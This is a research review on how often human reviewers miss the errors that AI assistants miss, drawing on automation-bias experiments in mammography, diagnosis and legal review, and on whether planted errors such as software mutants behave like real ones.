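These results call for caution because the models are old and because physicians could give only one diagnosis while the models were asked for five, which may have raised the physicians' miss rate. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer systems, though in very few cases. Five AI systems and a group of physicians diagnosed 150 primary-care cases, and only the first diagnosis on each list counted. All five systems were wrong on only eight cases, and every physician was also wrong on seven of those, although physicians were wrong only about 43% of the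 time overall.

Seven out of eight has a Wilson interval of 53% to 98%, so the result is imprecise. Problems with the cases could also explain it, because an answer counted as "wrong" if it disagreed with the reference diagnosis. If every physician and every AI system disagrees with that diagnosis, it may be wrong, or the case may lack the information needed to reach it. Errors that nobody catches, including planted ones, are therefore worth checking again.

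A person and a model can both get a case wrong but make different errors. Amoei and colleagues note that in the study of 2,133 cases, the errors of physicians and models were more diverse than the errors of different models. If a physician and a model give different wrong diagnoses, their disagreement can prompt someone to look again, but if both miss a planted error, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

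Breast screening also suggests that some items are hard for both people and AI. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two AI models on natural cancers that two radiologists had both missed during screening and that experts later found by reviewing the X-rays. They also compared where AI and radiologists located lesions. According to Amoei and colleagues, the study found that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. The study tested AI on cancers that people had missed, whereas the conditional miss rate starts from errors that the assistant missed.

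Average results don't show whether an AI system and people miss the same errors. For example, in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, a commercial AI system and 1,258 human readers examined X-rays that included 318 breasts with cancer. The AI system flagged 282 of them, and the readers flagged an average of 278.

The definition of a miss affected this comparison. When a catch required marking the actual lesion, sensitivity fell from 88.7% to 87.5% for the AI system and from 87.5% to 83.2% for the readers. Readers had sometimes flagged the correct breast because of the wrong spot.

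### How the answer depends on the kind of error

Some errors are hard to catch because the evidence for them is weak, as with a faint lesion or a misleading set of symptoms. People and AI tend to miss the same errors in these cases, and replacing the reviewer with another equally skilled person would probably not help much.

Other errors are hard to catch only for someone who lacks particular knowledge. The maintainer of a software project knows at once when an instruction describes a folder that doesn't exist. A billing specialist would probably recognise the rule that all four of Zietsman's AI tools missed. Reviewers with the relevant knowledge may catch most of the errors the assistant leaves, while those without it may catch none. For these errors, a conditional miss rate measured with specialists would be far too low for a team of generalists.

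Assistants have an advantage over people in catching tedious errors. Checking every cross-reference and recalculating every table takes patience more than expertise, and the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues found in published papers suggest that people often don't do it. An assistant that does this work well misses few such errors, but those few could still be a problem, because a person who rarely checks such details will probably miss them too.

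Omissions don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They are the assistants' most consistent weakness across psychology papers, clinical notes and instruction files, but they seem to give people less particular trouble. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though the task was different. If that pattern holds elsewhere, many of the errors an assistant misses will be omissions, but reviewers won't find them unusually hard to catch.

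Two checkers whose failures fall into the same category may still miss different errors. Amoei and colleagues give the example of anchoring, or fixing on an early idea. Physicians may anchor on their first impression of a patient, while a language model may anchor because of the order in which it received the facts. A list of failures would class both as anchoring, even if they happened on different patients.

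Combining different kinds of error can also completely hide a tendency for the assistant and the reviewer to miss the same errors. The following invented study has 100 numerical slips, which the assistant is good at catching, and 100 omissions, which the reviewer is good at catching.

| | Assistant misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numerical slips | 10 | 50 | 8 | 80% |
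| 100 omissions | 60 | 20 | 18 | 30% |
| All 200 errors | 70 | 70 | 26 | 37% |

The reviewer is more likely to miss an error of either kind if the assistant missed it too. The reviewer misses 50% of all slips but 80% of those the assistant missed, and 20% of all omissions but 30% of those the assistant missed. With both kinds combined, the rates are 35% and 37%, so the two appear to fail almost independently. This is because two effects nearly cancel out: the assistant and the reviewer struggle with the same hard examples of each kind, which increases the overlap in their misses, but they are good at catching different kinds of error, which reduces it.

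The conditional miss rate depends on the mix of errors in the material. It would be 60% if nine out of ten errors were slips, and 31% if nine out of ten were omissions.

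## Does seeing the assistant's output make people miss more?

In a 2004 breast-screening experiment, readers who saw a computer tool's marks missed 61% of the cancers that the tool had missed, while readers who saw the same films without the marks missed 43%. Later trials suggest that wrong AI advice also misleads physicians, even very experienced ones. The size of the effect in everyday work is much less certain. Even if an assistant makes people more likely to overlook the errors it misses, it can still reduce the total number that get through.

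Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept an automatic system's output, or take the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well, and give too little weight to contrary evidence. It can make people miss errors they would have caught alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the concept to aviation research.

### An experiment on a tool's failures

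For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) needed to know how often a reader fails when the machine has failed, so that they could model the reliability of the two together. The machine was R2 ImageChecker, which marks possible signs of cancer on a printed copy of a mammogram. In an earlier British trial, 50 readers had examined 180 cases with and without its marks. The marks had no significant effect on the share of cancers that readers caught (their sensitivity) or on the share of healthy women they correctly cleared. But the tool had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, which Alberdi and colleagues considered too few for their purpose.

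They therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The tool marked ten of the cancers correctly and missed the other 20. On nine of those it made no marks, and on 11 it marked only the wrong places. Twenty readers who had taken part in the earlier trial examined the films with the tool's marks and decided which women to recall for further tests.

The tool missed two-thirds of the cancers in the new set. Readers who realised this would probably have stopped trusting it, and the experiment would then have measured how people treat a tool they know is bad. To hide the failure rate, Alberdi and colleagues made the new set look like another part of the earlier trial, and nobody told the readers that the tool would do worse this time. The new set had as many cases as each of the trial's three sets, almost as many correctly marked cancers (ten, compared with 11 to 13) and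 only a few more cancers overall (30, compared with 15 to 25).

The disguise seems to have worked on at least some of the readers. Only ten returned a questionnaire about the new set, but four of them thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. The new set did have fewer marks, with none in 27 of the 60 cases, compared with 7 to 13 unmarked cases in each earlier set. Nine of the 27 women whose cases had no marks had cancer.

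On average, the readers caught 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers using the tool in the earlier trial. They caught only 21% of the cancers without marks, and two of those were missed by all 20 readers.

### Hard films or a misleading silence?

The tool's output might have misled the readers, or the cancers the tool missed might also be hard for people to detect. Alberdi and colleagues had not planned a comparison group, but they later added 19 other readers, who examined the same films without the tool's marks and caught 68% of the cancers.

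| Cancers | Number | Missed without marks | Missed with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 10 | 10% | 19% |
| Marked only in the wrong places | 11 | 34% | 47% |
| Not marked | 9 | 54% | 79% |
| All that the tool missed | 20 | 43% | 61% |

Readers who did not see the tool's output missed 43% of the cancers the tool missed but only 10% of those it marked correctly, so the cancers the tool missed were also harder for people to find. If the two groups of readers were otherwise alike, seeing the output added another 18 points to the miss rate. Without the unaided group, the researchers could not have separated these two causes and might have attributed both effects to the tool.

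Some of the cancers may have been invisible on the films. To check, Alberdi and colleagues asked six of the most senior unaided readers to look at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. Based on their judgements, the researchers classed six as probably undetectable, four of them unmarked and two wrongly marked.

Leaving those six out raised average sensitivity to 61% with marks and 73% without. Readers with marks caught 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without. For wrongly marked cancers, the figures were 55% and 67%. The conditional miss rate works out at about 53% with marks and 38% without, so the gap is nearly as wide as before. Both differences were still statistically significant.

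### How much of the gap came from the tool?

Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because the first group had finished before anyone planned the second. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided readers. Any effect of this difference should have favoured the aided group.

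There is reason to doubt that the tool's errors caused all of the extra misses. Aided readers missed 19% of the cancers that the tool marked correctly, compared with 10% for unaided readers, and neither missing nor misplaced marks can explain that difference. It isn't statistically significant, but aided readers also recalled fewer healthy women (10%, compared with 14%), so they may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance accounts for nine percentage points in every row of the table, 16 points of the 25-point difference remain for the unmarked cancers, but only 4 of the 13 points remain for the wrongly marked ones. The evidence that missing marks mislead people is therefore stronger than the evidence that misplaced marks do.

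The earlier trial also suggests that the table overstates the effect. Its version of the tool missed roughly 30% of cancers. At the miss rates in the table, readers would miss about 32% of all cancers with such a tool and about 20% without it. This prediction is rough because the new set contained harder cancers, but a loss of 12 percentage points would probably have shown up in a trial where 50 readers saw every case with and without the tool, and the trial found no significant loss.

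Half the women had cancer, far more than in real screening, but this can't explain the gap by itself because both groups saw the same films. A more serious limit is that only 14 of the cancers the tool missed were probably detectable. Only five of those were unmarked, too few to show how large the effect would be on other cancers.

### When the assistant wrote the error

ImageChecker checked existing films, so a reader could find a cancer by looking at the film even if the tool hadn't marked it. When an assistant drafts a text, the error is in the draft itself. The reviewer has to reject a fluent statement or notice a gap in a reply that seems complete, and the error goes out with the text if the reviewer does nothing.

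Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation with 20 primary-care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it, and the researchers checked whether the edits had removed the errors.

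The physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. Each one was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians and, given the average, can't have been missed by many more, so a single exceptionally hard error can't explain the result. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

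Since the assistant wrote the errors, the conditional and joint miss rates are both about 67%. This rate alone doesn't show automation bias, because the physicians might have missed just as many errors in a colleague's drafts. To test this, an experimenter could give some physicians the same drafts under a human author's name. Another group could write replies from scratch to show what errors people make without a draft, since they might avoid these four and make others.

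### Wrong advice compared with right advice

Several trials have instead given physicians an AI's answer to a diagnostic question and planted the errors in that answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups of 22. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged, and the other received them with errors inserted for three of the six cases.

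Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. Average scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and none had to use the recommendations.

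If those averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well where the advice was sound, then the second group missed the diagnosis in about 38% of the cases with wrong advice, four times the rate of the group with sound advice.

Both groups had AI advice, and the group with sound advice may have done better than it would have alone. Part of the difference between the groups could therefore come from help that the other group didn't get, rather than from harm done by the AI. Telling these apart would require a third group with no AI advice.

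*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar comparison that Dratsch and colleagues made with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
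|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a study with only right suggestions would have found that experience made little difference. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those ratings wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and almost a third of the later ones were wrong, so the table shows how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how often a real product would mislead them. A wrong rating also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

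*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes some evidence that incorrect AI advice is worse than none. In a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below the participants' baseline without advice.

### Fewer errors overall, despite some misplaced trust

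Trials that make the AI wrong in a third or half of cases expose automation bias well but provide little evidence of whether assistance is worthwhile. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant that made its own mistakes at its normal rate. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant never responds, so no opponent points out the flaws in the claim. Court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each debt-collection case against more than a dozen legal requirements.

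The AI assistant, based on GPT-4.1, read the case files and recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each of seven broad requirements. It supported each recommendation with quotations that users could open in the original document. Sixty-six law students, randomly assigned to work with or without it, each reviewed 12 real cases after 80 minutes of training. The researchers did not plant errors. They determined the correct answers by having three trained research assistants check each case and taking the majority view.

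Students with the assistant were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for those without, and they were 26% faster. They also missed fewer defects, 14 of 89 compared with 22 of 89. These totals come from adding up the published detection rates for each requirement, and they count a defect once for each student who reviewed it. Most of the improvement came from one requirement, that the plaintiff must not request more than the original complaint did.

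The aided students still showed some over-reliance. They corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but on those requirements they tended to be right less often than unaided students, though Worledge and colleagues describe the differences as small. The published accuracy figures imply that the assistant was wrong about 100 times in 1,428 decisions, the aided students about 90 times and the unaided students about 165 times. The assistant's correct recommendations therefore prevented far more errors than its wrong ones caused.

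These figures don't give a conditional miss rate, because a wrong recommendation could be a false alarm as well as a missed defect. If a student ran out of time on a case, the website recorded the unfinished requirements as satisfied, so any defect among them counted as a miss. This may have favoured the aided students, who worked faster. On the other hand, the unaided students had ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, so they may have performed better than hurried court staff would. A four-hour session can't show whether trust would grow into complacency after months of use.

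The contrast with ImageChecker may come largely from how easily people could check the output. A student could open a quotation and compare a date in a few seconds, but someone reading an unmarked film had no mark to check. The medical-education review likewise reports that people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where people can check an answer faster than they could produce one.

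### People who research a wrong answer

Checking takes far longer when the reviewer doesn't know the subject, the situation that most concerns AI oversight researchers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged an AI's answers to two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first study, 192 online participants answered four questions each. For each question, they recorded their answer and their confidence in it, questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat, and then answered again. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly, and they gave every participant exactly one question that it had answered wrong. On that question, 72 of the 192 participants ended up with the right answer, and about 62% did not.

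Not all of those 72 successes show that participants were good at finding errors. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

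Across all the questions, participants improved from 55% correct before the chat to 71% after it. They would have done better by copying the model's direct answers, which were 75% correct.

The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. In it, 106 paid freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they recorded their initial confidence, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

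Participants with the list were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for those without it. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have been 75% accurate. Participants grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. The effect still occurred when the last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer.

Another ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen one, but their scores varied much more. Two scored higher than all 106, and two scored lower than almost all of them. The group was very small and not randomly assigned, but its results are what one would expect if seeing the AI's answer moves people's accuracy towards the AI's own, helping the weakest reviewers and holding back the best.

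Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an older experiment in which people with an AI model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On its factual questions, participants may have succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy is sensible, but it depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, so it will work less well as models learn more. It also doesn't expose the model's mistakes on questions the person can't answer.

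### Why people miss more

The simplest explanation is that people search less. A reader who sees no marks on a film may spend less time on it or stop before covering all of it. In earlier experiments on simulated aviation tasks, researchers attributed missed events to this kind of drop in vigilance.

Alberdi and colleagues also suspected that a reader may notice a faint spot, see that the tool has not marked it and decide that it is harmless. The reader would then be using the tool to judge whether an area is dangerous, although its designers meant it only to help readers find suspicious areas.

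The earlier trial offers some support for this idea. When readers had been unsure about a healthy woman after reading her case without the marks, they tended to move closer to the correct decision, no recall, when they saw the marks. The lack of a mark on the doubtful spot may have reassured them. But some of that movement could be chance, because readers made a different decision about the same case 28% of the time, and an uncertain judgement about a healthy woman is likely to improve on any second look.

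Trusting the tool's silence can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks a spot has a 30% chance of being cancer, and the tool marks 90% of cancers and 40% of harmless spots. If the tool leaves this spot unmarked, the chance of cancer falls to about 7%:

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.067

A reader who ignored the absence of a mark would be ignoring good evidence. But if the spot belongs to a type of cancer that the tool marks only a third of the time, the same calculation gives 32%. The absence of a mark is then worthless as evidence, and a reader who relies on the tool's average performance will be badly wrong. To judge how much it means that the assistant didn't flag something, a reviewer needs to know how often the assistant catches that kind of error.

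The disguise in the 2004 experiment created this problem. The readers had learned from the earlier trial that the tool caught most cancers. They were then given a set in which it missed most of them, and they had no way of knowing that their trust was out of date. Real reviewers are in a similar position if an assistant is excellent on average but poor at catching one kind of error.

Silence can't explain the result of the second study by Recchia and colleagues, because the AI had given a full answer. They suggest confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A long answer may contain five true statements and one false one. Each time a person looks up a true statement and confirms it, the whole answer seems more trustworthy, although the conclusion may depend on the false one. A draft with an error could mislead a reviewer in the same way, since most of it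 is correct.

### Does it help to judge first?

The explanations above suggest that having reviewers form their own view before they see the assistant's output will only partly solve the problem. It should keep readers from skipping parts of the film that the tool didn't flag, since they will already have examined the whole film. But they can still dismiss a suspicious spot after seeing that the tool didn't flag it.

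In the 2004 experiment, the researchers told readers to examine the films in the usual way before looking at the marks. The gap between the groups still appeared, but nobody enforced the instruction, and some readers may not have followed it.

In both studies by Recchia and colleagues, people had to enter their own judgement before they saw anything from the AI, and they still moved towards its wrong answers. But in the first study, participants' initial answers were barely better than chance, so they had little reason to stand by them. An expert with a well-founded opinion might keep it.

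*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a test in which physicians made a diagnosis, saw a language model's output and then answered again. When the output was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, and one odds ratio of 46 has an interval from about 6 to 5,868. An unchanged answer is also not a failure if it was already right. The physicians rated the biased output less favourably, so they apparently noticed some of its faults.

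Another advantage of recording a first judgement is that it remains visible even if the reviewer later changes their mind. If a code reviewer lists a fault, then deletes it after reading an AI report that doesn't mention it, someone can see the deletion and ask for a reason. Requiring reviewers to justify every withdrawal would directly target the habit of explaining away a problem because the assistant didn't report it. But the justifications and the unaided first pass would both take up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

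Another option is to show people the case against the AI's answer. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the chat. They were more accurate than the others on questions where the model's initial answer was wrong, which is where help matters most for reducing errors that both the AI and the person miss. But this analysis was exploratory, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Their stated confidence also matched their results less well.

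Judging first is hardest to apply to drafts, because there is nothing to judge until the assistant has written something. A physician who wrote a full reply before reading the AI's version would save no time. A quicker compromise would be to read the patient's message, note the few facts that any safe reply must contain, and then look for each of them in the draft. Such a list would help the physician most in catching omissions. A list of facts helped the language model that Fox and colleagues used to check clinical notes.

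## Do planted errors stand in for real ones?

Planted errors are better for comparing two ways of checking than for estimating how many real errors would get through. A miss rate from planted errors applies to ordinary work only if the planted errors resemble natural ones. The experimenter may instead leave out kinds of error that occur in practice, plant the right kinds in the wrong proportions, make them easier or harder to notice than natural ones, or plant far more of them than reviewers normally meet.

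Researchers can correct the proportions with arithmetic if they know the real ones. Most of the evidence on the other differences comes from software engineers, who have planted bugs for about fifty years, and from psychologists who study how people search for rare things.

### Kinds of error that nobody planted

If a study plants no errors of a certain kind, it can't measure how often reviewers miss that kind, and reweighting its results can't fix this. Applying the study's overall miss rate to all errors assumes that reviewers catch that kind about as often as the kinds the study planted.

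The kinds of error missing from a planted set probably aren't random. Someone has to think of an error before planting it, so people probably leave out the errors they wouldn't notice in a colleague's work. A language model may have the same limit. If the model that writes the errors comes from the same family as the assistant, the test could lack exactly the errors that the assistant misses.

The instructions for writing errors can also exclude whole kinds of error. Xi and colleagues told their models to write only errors that a reader could detect from the paper's text. This is fair to whoever has to find them, but it excludes mistakes in the data or code behind a paper, which can invalidate its conclusions without being visible in the text. In early trials, the models also tended to write superficial or stylistic mistakes, until the researchers changed the instructions to require conceptual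 ones.

A reader can at least calculate how much leaving out one kind of error could change the result. Suppose a study reports a conditional miss rate of 38%, but a fifth of the errors that the assistant misses in real work are of a kind nobody planted. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 30%, if reviewers catch all of those errors, to about 50%, if they catch none.

### Correcting the proportions

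When a study has planted every important kind but in the wrong proportions, readers can reweight its results. The correct weight for each kind is its share of real errors multiplied by the assistant's miss rate on it, because the conditional miss rate covers only errors that the assistant missed:

conditional miss rate = sum of (real share × assistant's miss rate × reviewer's conditional miss rate) ÷ sum of (real share × assistant's miss rate)

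Both sums run over all kinds of error. Suppose an assistant misses 10% of wrong numbers and 50% of omissions, and reviewers then miss 20% of the wrong numbers and 70% of the omissions that the assistant missed. The table shows what happens to 1,000 errors under two mixes of wrong numbers and omissions.

| | Half wrong numbers, half omissions | 90% wrong numbers, 10% omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers the assistant misses | 50 | 90 |
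| Omissions the assistant misses | 250 | 50 |
| Wrong numbers both miss | 10 | 18 |
| Omissions both miss | 175 | 35 |
| Conditional miss rate | 62% (185 of 300) | 38% (53 of 140) |
| Joint miss rate | 18.5% | 5.3% |

The assistant performs the same in both columns, and so do the reviewers. An experimenter who planted equal numbers of the two kinds of error, a sensible way to measure each, would report 62% to an organisation whose true rate is 38%.

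Each kind of error should be weighted by the assistant's miss rate as well as by how common it is. Leaving out the miss rate gives 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70%, or 25%, in the right-hand column. This is too low because omissions make up only a tenth of the errors in the material but more than a third of those the assistant leaves behind.

### Why the real mix is seldom known

An organisation's records can't supply the real mix, because they contain only the errors that somebody found.

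Suppose the organisation with 900 wrong numbers and 100 omissions logs every error its assistant or reviewers catch. The log will contain 882 of the wrong numbers but only 65 of the omissions, so omissions will appear to be 7% of errors instead of 10%. Reweighting with the logged mix gives a conditional miss rate of about 33%.

Dividing the number of logged errors by the catch rate for planted ones gives the true total only if natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. In the study, the assistant and reviewers together caught 98% of planted wrong numbers and 65% of planted omissions. If they catch natural errors at the same rates, the correction recovers the true totals of 900 wrong numbers and 100 omissions. But if they catch only 40% of natural omissions, the log will contain 40 of them, and the correction will give about 62 instead of 100. The correction can't show whether planted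 errors stand in for real ones, because it assumes they do. And if the assistant and reviewers never catch a certain kind of error, the log will contain none of them, and the corrected count will also be zero.

A better source is an audit in which experts redo a random sample of the work from scratch, with far more time than reviewers normally get. But auditors miss things too. Lijo points out that an audit that catches some kinds of defect better than others can make two ways of working look different when they aren't. The same unevenness would distort an estimate of the error mix.

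Experimenters also have reasons of their own to depart from the real mix, as when Litvak added deletions to make the test harder.

### An estimate from the 1970s

Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s that a team could estimate how many bugs remained in a program by planting some extra ones. The team counts how many planted and real bugs its testers find, then calculates:

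estimated real bugs = real bugs found × planted bugs ÷ planted bugs found

If the team plants 100 bugs, and testers find 80 of them along with 40 real ones, the testers seem to catch 80% of bugs. At that rate, the program had about 50 real bugs, and about ten are left.

Mills's method resembles counting fish by netting a pond twice, with the planted bugs as the marked fish. It doesn't need two checkers who fail independently, but it does need planted and real bugs to be equally easy to find. If testers catch 80% of the planted bugs and 40 real ones, the method estimates that 10 real bugs are left. But if those 40 were only half of the real bugs, another 40 are left. The testers' results would be the same in both cases, so the team couldn't tell from them that the estimate was wrong.

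Applying a planted-error study's conditional miss rate to natural errors requires an even stronger assumption than Mills's, which was that one team of testers would find planted and real bugs equally often. It also requires that the assistant and the reviewer both miss the same error as often with natural errors as with planted ones. This overlap can differ even if each of them misses planted and natural errors at the same rate.

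### Are artificial bugs as hard to find as real ones?

Software researchers can compare planted and real bugs on a large scale because they check for bugs with automatic tests, which run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. Researchers can also plant bugs automatically by making one small change at a time to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a statement. They call the altered programs mutants.

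In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) examined eight programs. One was Space, a European Space Agency program of about 6,000 lines with 38 real bugs found during testing and use. The other seven were small programs in which experienced engineers had planted bugs by hand, trying to make them realistic. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and measured what share of the bugs and of the mutants each set caught.

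On the program Space, the average set of tests caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real bugs. On the other programs, the tests caught hand-planted bugs 6 to 34 percentage points less often than mutants. A single test had a 14% chance of exposing an average real bug in Space, but a 3.5% chance of exposing an average hand-planted bug. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants are a fair substitute for real bugs, while hand-planted bugs make tests look weaker than they are.

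The evidence against hand-planted bugs is somewhat indirect. No program had both real and hand-planted bugs, and Space, the program with real bugs, was more than ten times as long as any of the others. The researchers who first used the hand-planted bugs had also discarded about 38% because too many tests caught them and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. The remaining bugs may have been hard to catch because of this selection, not because people had invented them. Discarding easy errors in a planted-error study could have the same effect.

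*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used far more real bugs, 357 from five open-source programs, along with 230,000 mutants. When developers fix a bug, they usually add a test that would have exposed it. The researchers checked whether this test also caught any mutants that the existing tests had missed. If it did, a team trying to catch all the mutants would have had a reason to write a similar test, and might have found the real bug.

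The new tests caught extra mutants for 73% of the real bugs. For the other 95 bugs, Just and colleagues looked for the reason:

- 25 needed a better version of an existing type of change, such as swapping two inputs to a function
- 7 needed a new type of change
- 63 had no obvious equivalent among small changes

More than half of the last group, 37 bugs, were faulty algorithms that developers had to modify or rewrite. Small edits to a correct program are a poor imitation of a method that was wrong from the start. The same may be true of papers and contracts. Changing a figure in a sound analysis is easy, but it doesn't produce the flaws that arise when an author misunderstands the problem.

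Just and colleagues also asked whether sets of tests that catch more mutants catch more real bugs. For 182 of the 194 bugs with enough data, the sets that caught the bug caught significantly more mutants than the sets that missed it, even when the comparison covered only code that both sets had run. But this shows only that researchers can use mutants to rank sets of tests. The study didn't need to interpret the catch rates themselves, so it left in mutants that behave exactly like the original program, which no test can catch.

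### Does more effort explain the link?

Other researchers disagree about how strong the link is. Just and colleagues report that Namin and Kakarla repeated the Space experiment with a different tool for making mutants and found only a weak correlation.

Larger test sets catch more mutants (planted bugs) and more real bugs. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, suspected that this explained the correlation earlier studies had found between the two. When they compared test sets of equal size, on real bugs from large C and Java programs, the correlation became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs, and the rest mostly added noise.

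Among test sets of the same size, those that caught the most mutants still found significantly more real bugs than randomly chosen ones. Papadakis and colleagues therefore recommend using mutants to guide improvements to tests, even though a test set's catch rate on mutants predicts little about its catch rate on real bugs.

Studies of human reviewers could easily make the mistake that Papadakis and colleagues warn about. Reviewers who spend an hour on a document will catch more errors, both planted and natural, than those who spend ten minutes, so the two catch rates will rise together even if the two kinds of error have little in common. A fair comparison has to give all reviewers the same amount of time.

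The software evidence is also limited because automatic tests run a program without reading it, so a bug that is hard for tests to catch may be obvious to a person, or the reverse. These experiments also measured how often one checker catches bugs, not how often two checkers miss the same ones. They give good reason to doubt a miss rate taken straight from planted errors, but they don't show how far off a conditional miss rate would be.

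### Errors written by language models

Language models can write more varied errors than standard mutation tools, which make small changes from a fixed list. μBERT, an early example, uses a small language model to alter programs. *On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning based Mutant Selection* compared it with three other tools. μBERT's altered programs, or mutants, were relatively weak at leading testers to real bugs, but they gave the best results for the effort required. When a deep-learning system chose which mutants to use, μBERT did 12% better than the other tools. How planted errors are chosen can therefore matter as much as how they are written.

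Xi and colleagues had five models search for errors that GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted, and found that much depended on which model had written the errors.

| Model looking for errors | Caught, if Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them | Caught, if GPT 5 wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
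| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% |

All five models caught fewer of GPT 5's errors, by 7 to 13 percentage points, but their ranking was the same in both columns. This fits the pattern from software, where planted errors are more reliable for ranking checkers than for measuring how much they miss. Xi and colleagues can't say whether GPT 5 writes subtler errors or was better at filtering out its easy ones. The table also has no natural errors for comparison, so it doesn't show which model's errors are closer to the mistakes scientists make.

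Planted errors can be too easy to catch as well as too hard. Lijo warns that they can overstate detection, citing a 2026 comparison of AI code reviewers. Lijo's own experiment, in which an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, may include an example. One kind of planted error replaced a company's figure with another company's, so the same number appeared twice in the brief. When the AI reviewer could look up between one and nine figures, it caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. The repeated number may have made these errors easier to catch. A natural mix-up between two companies could also repeat a number, but many other natural errors would not.

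### People miss more when errors are rare

Experiments on visual search suggest that reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, whereas reweighting assumes that the share they miss of each kind stays the same. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for target objects in cluttered pictures. As in the laboratory experiment described earlier, the share of targets they missed was more than four times as high when one picture in a hundred contained a target as when half did, even though the rare targets were no harder to see.

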